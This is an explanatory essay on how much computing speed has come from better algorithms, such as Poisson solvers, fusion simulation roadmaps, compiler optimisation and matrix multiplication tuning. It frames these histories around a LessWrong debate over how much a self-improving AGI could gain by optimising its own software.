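# Algorithmic progress in computing and how much a self-optimising AI could gain from better algorithms

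## The claim and the terms it needs

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a class of problems, such as putting names in alphabetical order or calculating how a hot gas will flow. A program is the code that carries out the method on a particular machine. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach a result with less computation than earlier ones. Computers do more work each decade partly because engineers build faster chips and partly because mathematicians and programmers find better algorithms. On some problems, the algorithms have contributed more than the chips.

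This history matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI systems are software. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can handle the wide range of intellectual problems that people handle, including ones its designers did not foresee. Writing better programs is one such problem, so an AGI could improve the programs it consists of. With algorithms that needed a tenth of the computation, it could do the same work on a tenth of the hardware, or more work on the hardware it had. People who agree that an AGI would gain something this way disagree about whether it would gain less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) or many. The size of the gain matters because a company can triple its computing power by buying three times as many chips, but nobody can buy ten thousand times as many chips as the largest AI companies already own.

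### The exchange on LessWrong

The disagreement is clear in a comment thread under *Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long argued about the future of AI. Other users were linking to the post by May 2013, and an index of the forum's posts, *Original research on Less Wrong*, lists the user John_Maxwell_IV as its author. "Foom" is slang for a self-improving AI whose abilities increase very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

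Maxwell saw a decent chance that a self-improving AI would instead grow smoothly, at an exponential rate or more slowly. An AGI as able as all the world's AI researchers together would then progress at the same pace as they do, and would take decades to double its own intelligence. He based part of his case on the histories of computer chips, compilers, databases and AI research. He set chips aside as an outlier among technologies. He cited an estimate that thirty years of research on compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, had made typical programs only three to eight times faster. Database benchmarks had also improved mainly because of better chips. Maxwell guessed that average performance is hard to improve across a huge variety of cases, such as the programs a compiler must handle or the tasks an AGI must handle.

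A commenter objected that the compiler figure holds too much fixed. Recompiling an old program decades later measures only the improvement in compilers, but a scientist returning to the same question would write a different program with better methods. The commenter cited a graph for plasma simulation and put the gain from better methods at about a thousandfold. An AGI could presumably optimise its choice of algorithms as well as the compilation of its code. The commenter granted that returns would eventually diminish, but nobody can say how many factors of ten the AGI would gain before then. The first AGI in particular would have a lot to gain, because it would run on new algorithms that nobody had yet had time to improve.

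The reply takes up only a few lines, and its conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Better algorithms have brought gains of about a thousandfold on real problems.
2. The first AGI will run on new algorithms, and new algorithms are seldom close to the best possible.
3. An AGI can find the better ones.
4. Gains in the parts of the system carry over to the whole.

The commenter argued for the premises about past gains and new algorithms, but assumed that an AGI could find better methods. The commenter did not discuss the step from the parts to the whole, though Maxwell had devoted a section of his post to it.

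### How large a gain is

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed result, so halving the computation doubles the efficiency. Some improvements raise efficiency by a fixed factor, and others by a factor that depends on the size of the problem.

Take a sorted list of a million names and the task of finding one of them. A program can check the names one by one, which takes up to a million comparisons. It can also look at the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot hold the target, look at the middle of what remains, and go on halving. Twenty halvings are enough, because twenty doublings of one make slightly more than a million. The advantage depends heavily on how long the list is:

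| Names in the list | Comparisons, one by one (at most) | Comparisons, by halving (at most) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | about 33 million |

Searching a sorted list of names by repeated halving instead of one by one gives an asymptotic gain, a speed-up that grows with problem size because the number of steps grows more slowly. Checking *n* names one by one takes *n* comparisons, while halving takes about log₂ *n*, the number of times *n* can be halved before reaching one. A constant-factor gain is about the same at every problem size. For example, if a better compiler let the one-by-one search make each comparison in a third of the time, the search would run three times faster on seven names or a billion.

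Constant factors still matter. If each halving step took ten times as long as a simple check, checking names one by one would be faster on any list of fewer than about 60 names. Halving also works only on a sorted list, and sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons, so reading through an unsorted list is faster when there is only one name to find. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the size of the problem and how the algorithm will be used.

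A figure like "a thousandfold" therefore applies to one problem size, and the same change of method might give a tenfold gain on a smaller problem and a millionfold gain on a larger one. The commenter called the plasma graph pretty typical of a wide class of problems in computational mathematics. That may well be right, but the thread supports it with only one graph and a practitioner's impression. The histories of physics simulation, optimisation software and matrix multiplication show how often gains of that size have occurred and at what problem sizes. Surveys of many algorithms help show whether the famous cases became famous because they were unusual.

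### Whether the first AGI would have much to gain

When other users asked why the first AGI's algorithms should be suboptimal, the commenter admitted to some handwaving. A first AGI would contain *some* new algorithm by definition, since something must separate it from the narrower systems before it. The claim that it would contain many new algorithms, and that they would be poor, needs an argument, and the commenter argued by induction. People rarely find the best algorithm for a complicated problem on the first attempt. Even sorting, a simple problem with exact solutions, has a hundred or so algorithms, and the best one depends on the application and the hardware. The situation is worse for harder problems. Specialists in inferring hidden causes from noisy measurements still mostly rely on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging over many random trials and have a reputation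 as what people use until somebody knows the right way.

That makes it likely that some room for improvement would exist, but it doesn't show how much. Another user in the thread pointed out that being imperfect does not imply having much room for improvement. For example, perfecting an algorithm that is 80% as efficient as the best possible one would make it 1.25 times faster. A different commenter based an objection on the fact that efficiency cannot exceed 100%.

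The word "new" is also harder to justify now. *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?*, a question posted later on the same forum, begins by observing that modern machine learning is ordinary software that people have already worked hard to optimise. If the first AGI develops from language models, many of its algorithms will be ones that researchers have tuned for years, so some of the room for improvement that the commenter expected in a new invention may already be gone. Evidence on this comes from how fast language model training has been getting more efficient and whether that pace is falling. Lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm for a problem can use less than a stated amount of computing resources, also help for the problems where mathematicians have found them.

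### What an AGI would be doing

At about the same time, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) listed the ability to improve its own algorithms among the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. Such a mind might make an algorithm faster, less memory-intensive or less dependent on assumptions. In the simplest case, it would find a paper describing an improved version of an algorithm it already uses and switch to that version. It could also try changes on thousands of copies of itself, test the copies over a long period and delete those that had not benefited.

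As evidence that the gains could be large, Sotala cited a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On one benchmark problem in production planning, performance had improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Human researchers achieved this over fifteen years on one family of problems. The result supports the premise that large gains happen, but it doesn't show how quickly an AGI could make similar gains in its own algorithms, and Sotala gave no estimate of that in the passage.

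"Optimising one's algorithms" can in fact mean four different activities, and arguments on both sides slide between them.

An AGI might compile the same program better. The method and its steps stay the same, but the machine instructions become more efficient. The gain is usually a constant factor. Maxwell's compiler figures measure only this kind of improvement.

A self-optimising AI might select among published algorithms, as in Sotala's simplest case. Because the best method varies with the data and the machine, a system that chose well each time could beat one that always used the same good method. The most it can gain is the difference in performance between the algorithms it uses now and the best that anyone has found.

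A self-optimising AI might invent a new algorithm. Mathematics limits how much any algorithm can improve on existing ones, but for most problems nobody knows that limit. Past discoveries give some idea of how often large improvements occur and how much work they take.

Or it might replace the problem with an easier one that serves as well. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In Maxwell's thread, one user pointed out that doubling the hardware might only take an exact method from 1,000 cities to 1,001 in the worst case. Another answered that the right approximation algorithm changes this. A delivery firm that accepts a route a few per cent longer than the shortest loses little and saves an enormous amount of computation. Sotala added that many problems that are intractable in general have efficient algorithms when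 the inputs have some helpful structure. Gains of this kind can be the largest, but they are also the hardest to score, because algorithmic efficiency is defined for a fixed result and here the result has changed. Whether the easier answer is good enough depends on who is using it and for what.

Records of past speed-ups often mix these software gains with gains from better hardware. *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?* separates them by dividing software performance into four factors: the algorithms, the fit between the program and the hardware, the speed of the hardware on a single sequence of steps, and the amount of work that can run in parallel. Selecting or inventing an algorithm changes the first factor, while compiling changes the fit. Parallelism involves both hardware and algorithms, since it depends on the number of processors and on whether the algorithm can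 use them.

*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a LessWrong post that was drawing comments in January 2014, questions whether an AGI with access to its own source code would know how to improve it. The post compares this to DNA. People can buy a readout of their own DNA for a few thousand dollars, but no one has used it to become a genius by editing their genes. One user in Maxwell's thread went further and doubted that an AGI built as a neural network would have readable code at all, since what such a network learns is stored in a mass of numbers that no programmer wrote.

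The DNA comparison looks weaker on closer inspection, because a person cannot alter a gene, rerun himself and compare the results the same afternoon, whereas a digital mind could do something close to that with its copies. The point about neural networks is correct about the learned numbers, but the procedures that train and run the network are ordinary code written by engineers, and an AI that can improve other people's programs can read that code too. So the sceptics have shown that self-access is not enough. The AI also needs skill, and there is now direct evidence about that from AI systems that improve the software they run on.

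### From the parts to the whole

Suppose an AGI does find an algorithm that makes one of its components a thousand times faster. How much faster does the AGI become? Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the answer. If a component accounts for a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

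Sotala used the law for parallel processors, with *s* as their number, but the arithmetic is the same for any source of speed-up. If one kind of calculation fills 90 hours of a 100-hour job, making it 1,000 times faster cuts those 90 hours to about five minutes. The other 10 hours don't change, so the job takes 10.09 hours and the speed-up is 100/10.09, or 9.9. Those 10 hours are now 99% of the total, so even an infinitely fast algorithm would raise the speed-up only to 10.

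Maxwell argued in his post that if intelligence spreads its computation over many modules, improving one of them does little. Similarly, a programmer who spends 5% of the working day searching through code gains only about 5% from a perfect search tool. Suppose a system has ten modules that each take the same amount of time. Making one module a thousand times faster speeds up the whole system by 11%. Doing the same for nine modules makes the system 9.9 times faster, and it becomes a thousand times faster only when all ten are improved. A single module that can't be sped up can therefore prevent nearly all of the gain. Some of the slow parts may not be computation at all. As one commenter noted, a faster mind that has to run an experiment still has to wait for the result.

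Other users replied that people put effort into removing bottlenecks. The economy is about as mixed a process as there is, yet it has grown by orders of magnitude because people who run short of one thing find a substitute, as they did when mineral oil replaced whale oil. An AGI could likewise replace a slow module or do without it. Sotala's paper gives a technical version of this reply, citing an observation that John Gustafson made in 1988. Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, but in practice people with more computing power take on larger jobs. The part that grows tends to be the part that already runs fast, so *f* moves towards 1 and the maximum speedup rises.

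Both replies are sound, but each changes the claim slightly. Gustafson's observation is about doing more work in the same time, which doesn't help someone who wants the same work done sooner. Substitution in the economy took generations, so it is better evidence that bottlenecks are eventually overcome than that they are overcome quickly. For an AI system, the overall speedup depends largely on *f*. If one operation accounts for 99% of the computation, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the whole 91 times, and if it accounts for 99.9%, 500 times. Engineers can measure how far AI workloads concentrate in a few operations, especially matrix multiplication, and how much the gain in an optimised component differs from the gain in the whole system.

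## Physics simulation

The plasma graph the commenter cited comes from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a two-volume report to the US Department of Energy nicknamed SCaLeS, whose second volume is dated 2004. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into electrons and nuclei. Fusion researchers confine it with magnetic fields, often inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. They simulate it partly because it can suddenly become unstable. The graph covers magnetohydrodynamics (MHD) simulations, which treat the plasma as a fluid that conducts electricity.

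The graph appears in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003), by Stephen Jardin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In the version in *Coarse Grained Roadmap for M3D Development* (Jardin and Keyes, 2007), one line shows how much faster simulations became from hardware alone, as physicists moved from Cray supercomputers to machines with a thousand processors. A second line adds the gains from better algorithms, including new ways of stepping through time and better solvers for the equations at each step. The commenter estimated that algorithms contributed about a thousandfold speedup.

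### Effective speed

The vertical axis shows "effective sustained speed" in equivalent gigaflops, where a gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations per second. Jardin gives no formula, but the unit implies one:

effective speed = actual speed × (operations the old method needs / operations the new method needs)

Suppose a machine runs at 1 gigaflop and a new method needs a thousandth of the operations that the old one did. The old method would need a 1,000-gigaflop machine to finish in the same time, so the first machine's effective speed with the new method is 1,000 gigaflops.

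Whoever uses the formula to draw the graph has to choose which old method to compare against, and a poor one makes the gain look larger. They also have to choose a problem size, because the ratio of operations usually changes with it, and decide when two simulations have given equally good answers. Another physicist could have chosen differently and drawn the second line higher or lower without making a mistake.

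The report's purpose also matters, because David Keyes, an applied mathematician and one of its editors, described it in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (Keyes, 2003) as likely to strengthen the department's commitment to simulation. The report recommended continued investment in algorithms, on the grounds that theory and algorithms had contributed as much to simulation over six decades as hardware and software had. Keyes also explained why faster chips alone improve resolution only modestly. Doubling the resolution in time and all three dimensions of space multiplies the work by sixteen, so a computer a thousand times faster makes the simulation less than six times finer.

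### Poisson's equation

The claim is easier to check on a single equation than on a whole plasma code. Poisson's equation relates a quantity that varies through space, such as electric potential, to its sources, such as electric charge. To solve it on a computer, a programmer lays a grid over a cube, with *n* points along each side. The equation relates the value at each point to the values at its six neighbours, which gives *n*³ linear equations in *n*³ unknowns, or 262,144 of each when *n* = 64. Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, listed, in chronological order, four methods of solving these equations.

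Gaussian elimination is the schoolbook method of subtracting multiples of one equation from others until a single unknown is left. If the programmer numbers the points layer by layer, each equation links only unknowns whose numbers differ by at most *n*², so the non-zero coefficients lie in a band about that wide. Removing one unknown means updating about *n*² coefficients in each of about *n*² equations, which takes about *n*⁴ operations. Removing all *n*³ unknowns therefore takes about *n*⁷ operations.

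Successive over-relaxation starts from a guess and improves it by sweeping repeatedly through the grid. Each sweep moves every value towards the one that would satisfy its equation, overshooting by a fixed factor. Without the overshoot, corrections spread so slowly that the program needs about *n*² sweeps, but the best overshoot reduces this to about *n*. Each sweep takes about *n*³ operations. Finer grids need a few more sweeps because a more accurate answer is worth computing on them, so the total is about *n*⁴ log *n*.

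The conjugate gradient method treats the solution as the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface and moves downhill, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. Alone, it takes about *n* steps, no better than over-relaxation. The operation count that Keyes lists, *n*^3.5 log *n*, requires a preconditioner, a quick transformation that makes the bowl rounder and can cut the number of steps to about √*n*.

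Multigrid speeds up the sweeping methods, which quickly remove errors that jump from one grid point to the next but barely reduce errors that vary slowly across the cube. After a few sweeps, the program transfers the remaining error to a grid with half as many points per side. A slow variation spans fewer points there, so it changes more from one point to the next and a few sweeps can reduce it. The program repeats this on coarser grids until the problem is trivial, then carries the corrections back up to the finest grid. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the last, so one full cycle takes 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7 of the work on the finest grid. Full multigrid starts on the coarsest grid and uses each solution as the first guess for the next finer one. It then needs only a fixed number of cycles however large *n* is, so the total work is proportional to *n*³.

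The table below puts *n* = 64 into Keyes's formulas, with logarithms to base 2 and all constant factors left out:

| Method | Year | Cost | Operations at *n* = 64 | Gain over elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded Gaussian elimination | 1947 | *n*⁷ | 4.4 trillion | 1 |
| Successive over-relaxation | 1950 | *n*⁴ log *n* | 101 million | 44,000 |
| Conjugate gradients, preconditioned | 1971 | *n*^3.5 log *n* | 12.6 million | 350,000 |
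| Full multigrid | 1984 | *n*³ | 262,144 | 16.8 million |

For *n* = 64, the overall gain is *n*⁷/*n*³ = *n*⁴ = 16,777,216, or exactly 24 doublings. If chips double in power every eighteen months, 24 doublings take 36 years, about the time between the first method and the last. Keyes concluded that algorithms and hardware had each contributed a factor of 16 million. On a fixed machine, the algorithmic gain would cut a six-month calculation to one second.

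The exact tie depends on the choice of grid. With *n* = 16, the same change of method gains a factor of 65,536, equivalent to 24 years of chip improvements, and with *n* = 1,024 it gains about 10¹², equivalent to 60 years. In his slides *Scalable Solver Strategies for MHD* (Keyes), Keyes called the 64-point cube a small problem and expected much larger gains from larger ones.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting year. Most of the gain at *n* = 64 came in the first three years, when over-relaxation replaced elimination. Over the next 34 years, algorithms added a factor of 384, while chips on the same schedule improved by a factor of more than six million. Sipics (2006) reported in *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers* that Keyes once offered to bet that someone could make the case that algorithms had outpaced Moore's law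 from any starting year in any field of simulation. To win for Poisson's equation from 1950 to 1984, he would need a grid with roughly 360,000 points along each side, which is more than any computer's memory can hold.

These comparisons are also between formulas rather than measured running times. Nobody could have timed the 1947 method on this cube in 1947, because no machine of the time could store the roughly *n*⁵ numbers it needs, about a billion. Leaving out constant factors probably overstates multigrid's advantage, since a real solver does many operations for each unknown. The true ratio at *n* = 64 is likely somewhat below 16.8 million, though still enormous.

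### Where the gain stops

A program that reports *n*³ values needs at least *n*³ operations to write them down. The number of operations multigrid needs is already proportional to *n*³, so no later algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor on this problem. *Multigrid Methods in Lattice Field Computations* (Brandt, 1992) describes multigrid's aim as an amount of computation that rises as slowly as possible with the number of unknowns. The mathematician Achi Brandt, whom Keyes credits with full multigrid, had reached that aim for Poisson's equation by 1984. An AI that started with elimination could therefore gain a factor of millions by switching to multigrid, but one that started with multigrid could gain only a constant factor.

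Those constants can still matter, partly because computers change. In *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD*, Keyes (2012) estimated that fetching a number from main memory already took about a thousand times as long as doing arithmetic on it. The method that does the least arithmetic may therefore not be the fastest if it moves too much data. In *Designing a New Poisson Solver for Exascale Architectures*, Colella (2018) set out to redesign a solver for this equation because new machines had plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little capacity to move and store data.

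The one way around the *n*³ limit is to avoid computing the full solution. Keyes suggested that scientists check whether they need the solution at every point, and whether another formulation would take less time and energy to give the quantities they observe. Much of the progress in plasma simulation has come from this approach.

### Gains in working fusion codes

Better solvers produced measured gains in real fusion codes that were far smaller than a factor of a million. M3D and NIMROD, two of the main American codes for simulating tokamaks, both spent more than 90% of their running time solving linear equations. Keyes reported in 2008 that multigrid had made M3D about five times faster. Berkeley Lab's *CRD’s AMR Methods Accelerate MHD Simulations* (2004) reported that new solver software made M3D solve its linear systems two to three times faster.

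Amdahl's law accounts for part of the difference. If solving takes 90% of the run time, making the whole program five times faster requires a solver nine times faster. The programmers were also replacing reasonably modern methods in M3D, rather than the elimination method of 1947.

Oddly, NIMROD became faster by going back to elimination. Its iterative method had trouble with its awkward equations, so its developers switched to SuperLU, a parallel program for direct elimination. According to Keyes, two-dimensional tests ran a hundred times faster, but full three-dimensional runs only about five times. *Improved Algorithm Speeds Up Fusion Code by a Factor of 5* (2003), from the US national computing centre NERSC, gave a similar figure of four to five. The ranking in the Poisson table holds for large, well-behaved problems, but NIMROD's two-dimensional systems had only 10,000 to 100,000 unknowns.

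Solvers become more important as simulations grow. In his slides, Keyes considered a code that spends half its time on the solver. If the solver's running time grows as the 1.5th power of the problem size while the rest grows in proportion to it, the solver takes up nearly all the time after the problem size doubles several times. A better solver then speeds up nearly the whole program, so a fivefold gain on the problems of 2003 could be much larger on the problems physicists wanted to run next.

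### The ITER roadmap

Jardin and Keyes most wanted to simulate ITER, the international fusion reactor planned for southern France. They began with CDX-U, a small tokamak with a plasma 22 centimetres in radius, and estimated how much computation the same kind of simulation would need for ITER, whose plasma is two metres in radius and much hotter. The important layers in ITER's plasma are about 0.08 millimetres thick, compared with 2 millimetres in CDX-U, so the grid has to be finer. The instabilities grow more slowly, so the simulation has to cover a longer time, and it also needs shorter time steps. Multiplying grid points by time steps gave them about 6 × 10¹² for CDX-U and 6 × 10²⁴ for ITER, a difference of twelve orders of magnitude.

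In 2006 they published a breakdown of how to make up those twelve orders of magnitude in about a decade. They expected hardware to supply three, half from more processors and half from faster and more efficient ones, and algorithms to supply the other nine. Keyes told Sipics that the algorithms could cut the calculation from 10²⁴ operations to 10¹⁵. Running at its benchmark speed, the fastest supercomputer of June 2006 would take 113 years to do the larger calculation and four seconds to do the smaller one.

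Four of the nine orders of magnitude were expected to come from adaptive grids, which put many points where the plasma changes sharply and few where it is smooth. Suppose the thin layers where it changes sharply fill 1% of the volume, and points elsewhere can be 100 times further apart. A coarse grid over the whole reactor has 1/100³, or a millionth, as many cells as a fine one. The layers need fine spacing only in the direction that crosses them, so they add 1% × 1/100², another millionth. The total is two millionths of the original number, a 500,000-fold reduction. Jardin and Keyes counted only four orders of magnitude, and said even this might be conservative.

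Jardin and Keyes expected higher-order elements, which represent the solution inside each cell with a more flexible curve, to reduce computation by one order of magnitude. The error shrinks with the square of the grid spacing in the simplest methods and with the fourth power in a fourth-order method. In Keyes's example, keeping the error to one part in 10,000 takes about 100 points per dimension with the simple method and 10 with the fourth-order one. Each higher-order element takes more computation, so the net gain depends on the problem's size. For one two-dimensional test equation, Jardin and Keyes calculated savings by a factor of 1.7 with 10 simple elements per side, 30 with 100 and 440 with 1,000.

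Coordinates that follow the magnetic field would give another order of magnitude. Plasma disturbances stretch out along field lines and vary quickly across them, so a grid aligned with the field needs few points along it. *Simulation of Microturbulence in Magnetic Fusion Experiments* gives an example grid for a full-size device, with about 64 points along the field and roughly 1,000 and 3,000 in the two directions across it.

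The last three orders of magnitude depended on implicit time-stepping. An explicit method calculates the next state of the plasma directly from the present one. Each step takes little computation, but it has to be shorter than the time the fastest wave takes to cross one grid cell, or small errors grow until they swamp the answer. An implicit method finds the next state by solving a set of equations that the next state must satisfy, and it can stay stable with far longer steps. The fastest waves in ITER are up to a million times faster than the motions that physicists care about. If an implicit step takes a thousand times as much computation as an explicit one but the simulation needs a million times fewer steps, the total computation falls by a factor of a thousand.

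Adding processors doesn't remove the problem with explicit steps. Keyes considered a wave simulation that takes one day on a cube with 1,000 cells per side. With ten times as many cells per side and a thousand times as many processors, it takes ten days, because the finer grid requires ten times as many steps, which must run one after another. Repeating both increases brings the time to about three months.

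Several of these savings work by giving up accuracy that nobody needs. An adaptive grid is less accurate in the smooth parts of the plasma, and a long implicit step doesn't follow the fast waves at all. The algorithmic advances on the SCaLeS report's companion graph for combustion include an even clearer example, the "low Mach" model, which removes sound waves from the equations for a flame. In each case physicists solve an easier problem, and the gain counts only if they have judged correctly what they can ignore. Going from elimination to multigrid involves no such judgement, because both methods solve the same equations for the same *n*³ values.

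### How much of the forecast came true

The roadmap's "hardware 3, software 9" was a forecast, not a record of past gains. Its baseline was explicit time steps on a uniform grid, which physicists had already improved on. The SCaLeS graph shows semi-implicit methods among the advances of earlier decades, so part of the three orders of magnitude for implicit stepping was probably in use before the forecast began. Multiplying the roadmap's nine orders for software by the thousandfold gain on the graph would count some of the same progress twice. In 2003 Jardin estimated that complete modelling of an ITER-class experiment still required a 100- to 10,000-fold increase in effective speed. A different baseline probably explains much of the gap between that estimate and the roadmap's twelve orders of magnitude.

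Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the whole roadmap, but there is evidence on several of its parts. By 2007 one group had simulated the injection of a fuel pellet into a plasma using an adaptive grid of 113,408 cells, with the finest grid covering only 0.015% of the volume. A uniform grid at the same finest resolution would have needed about a billion cells, nearly four orders of magnitude more. Another adaptive plasma code, built by Jardin's group with Berkeley Lab, ran 25 to 30 times faster than a uniform-grid code would have. Field-following coordinates had already saved a factor of 100 in a plasma turbulence code, ten times what the roadmap assumed.

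The evidence for implicit methods is more mixed. A prototype that Keyes described in 2008 ran about five times faster than its explicit counterpart, well short of a thousand, though on a much easier problem than ITER. Jardin later wrote, in *Review of Implicit Methods for the Magnetohydrodynamic Description of Magnetically Confined Plasmas*, that implicit algorithms were essential for predicting the slow instabilities in the experiments of the day. Farmakalides (2023) wrote that explicit simulation of disruptions, the events in which a tokamak loses control of its plasma, was still unfeasible because it needed too many time steps, and was designing a partly implicit scheme to avoid this. Physicists therefore rely on the longer steps that implicit methods allow, but this doesn't establish that those steps gave the full thousandfold speedup.

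The larger uncertainty is whether the gains multiply. A gain of nine orders of magnitude requires one code to combine all four techniques at full strength, and they interfere with each other. Jardin noted in 2003 that adaptive grids still had to be extended to work with implicit equations. Keyes warned Sipics that the best solvers worked much less well on high-order elements than on simple ones, and implicit stepping depends on those solvers at every step. Speedups of 10,000 times in one code and 100 times in another are good evidence for each technique separately, but weaker evidence that a single program could run a million times faster.

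Jardin and Keyes thought labour was the main thing missing. Most of the algorithms they relied on already existed, but the plan needed people to adapt them and build them into the leading codes. Much of the expected gain therefore lay in applying published methods, which an AI could do without discovering new mathematics, provided it could make those methods work together.

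## Compilers and code tuning

Jardin and Keyes planned to speed up fusion simulations by having people rewrite them to use better methods. A compiler has much less freedom, because the instructions it produces must give the same results as the programmer's code.

A compiler can speed up a program by keeping a number inside the processor instead of fetching it from memory each time. It can also move a calculation out of a loop so that it runs once instead of a million times, and delete code whose result nothing uses. But it almost never changes the algorithm. It can speed up each comparison in a one-by-one search of a list, but it won't switch to binary search, which repeatedly halves the list, because that requires a sorted list and the code usually doesn't guarantee one.

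Even rearranging a sum can break the rule, because computers round the results. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, since the format has no room for the last digit. Evaluating 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A compiler normally keeps the programmer's order unless the programmer turns on an option that allows reordering.

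### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting offered a slightly tongue-in-cheek counterpart to Moore's law, saying that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He suggested testing this by compiling some programs with and without optimisation and taking the ratio of their running times as the gain from optimisation research. He assumed a ratio of about 4 after 36 years of research, or two doublings.

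Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor, using a standard set of benchmark programs called SPEC95. Eight of the programs work mostly with whole numbers, including a Go player, a file compressor and a compiler. Optimisation made these 3.3 times faster on average, with individual gains from 2.4 to 5.0. The other nine are scientific programs that work mostly with floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, and they became 8.1 times faster on average. Two programs that sped up about 17-fold raised that average considerably, and the median gain was 5.9.

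Maxwell's case in *Why AI may not foom* is based on these figures. Maxwell dated the compiler research from about 1970, but Scott counted 45 years from 1955. Over 45 years, a factor of 3.3 is a doubling every 26 years, and a factor of 8.1 is a doubling every 15 years. Scott estimated that hardware improved by 60% a year, which is a doubling about every year and a half.

Weaknesses in the design could bias the result in either direction. Scott pointed out that his C compiler still tidied the code somewhat with optimisation switched off, so the test probably understates the total gain since 1955. But he took the optimised results from the manufacturer, Compaq, which could choose the best settings for each program, and most users would get less. For the scientific programs, he switched optimisation off in GNU's Fortran compiler, while Compaq presumably used its own, so part of the 8.1 may come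 from the difference between the two compilers.

The test also can't show when the progress happened, because it measures the gain from optimisation on one machine at one time, and most of that gain could have been in place by 1980. Some gains from code optimisation may also have been counted as hardware progress. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) reports the objection that chip designers eventually build some code optimisations into the hardware. Scott cited the computer scientist Bill Pugh for another benefit of good optimisation, that it lets programmers use convenient high-level languages without losing too much speed.

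A direct comparison of old and new compilers showed even slower progress. For *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, a programmer compiled one graphics library with versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law predicts a 1.5-fold speed-up over that interval, but most of the code ran only 10–20% faster, some of it ran up to 5% slower, and compiling took twice as long. At that rate, speed doubles in about 50 years. The programmer called the test unscientific and spent only an evening on it, and people had already tuned the library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. Still, the result is consistent with Scott's conclusion that better compilers speed up the same program only slowly.

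### One matrix multiplication, 53,000 times faster

A programmer who is free to rewrite the program can do far better. The best-known demonstration is in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, by the MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020). They argued that better software, algorithms and chip designs could keep computers improving once manufacturers can no longer shrink transistors. Their example was multiplying two large square matrices, or tables of numbers. John Hennessy (2020), a computer architect, summarised the result on a slide as successive speedups of about 50, 7, 20 and 9 times, which multiply to about 63,000.

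Leiserson (2018) had taught a more detailed version in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, with a slightly smaller total. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and the machine's 18 processor cores can together do 836 billion arithmetic operations per second.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total speed-up | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
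| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Matrices cut into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Recursive splitting | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
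| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

The Python version repeats one multiplication and one addition about 69 billion times, and each repetition takes nearly 900 processor clock cycles. Almost all of that time is overhead, because Python's interpreter has to read and decode each statement every time the program reaches it. A C compiler translates the code once, before the program runs.

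Several later gains come from using memory more efficiently. The processor fetches numbers from main memory in blocks of eight adjacent numbers, and the machine stores each matrix row by row. A loop that runs down a column uses one number from each block and wastes the other seven. Reordering the three nested loops makes the program run along the rows instead, and the fastest order is 17 times faster than the slowest. Cutting the matrices into tiles lets the program reuse numbers while they are still in the cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor. The simple loops access memory about 16.8 million times to compute one row of 4,096 results. Computing the same number of results as a 64 by 64 tile takes about 530,000 accesses. Tiling made the program only 1.7 times faster, because the program hadn't been spending all its time waiting for memory.

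Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler used the newest ones only after Leiserson specified the chip the program would run on and allowed the compiler to reorder the arithmetic. Choosing the instructions by hand then nearly doubled the speed again.

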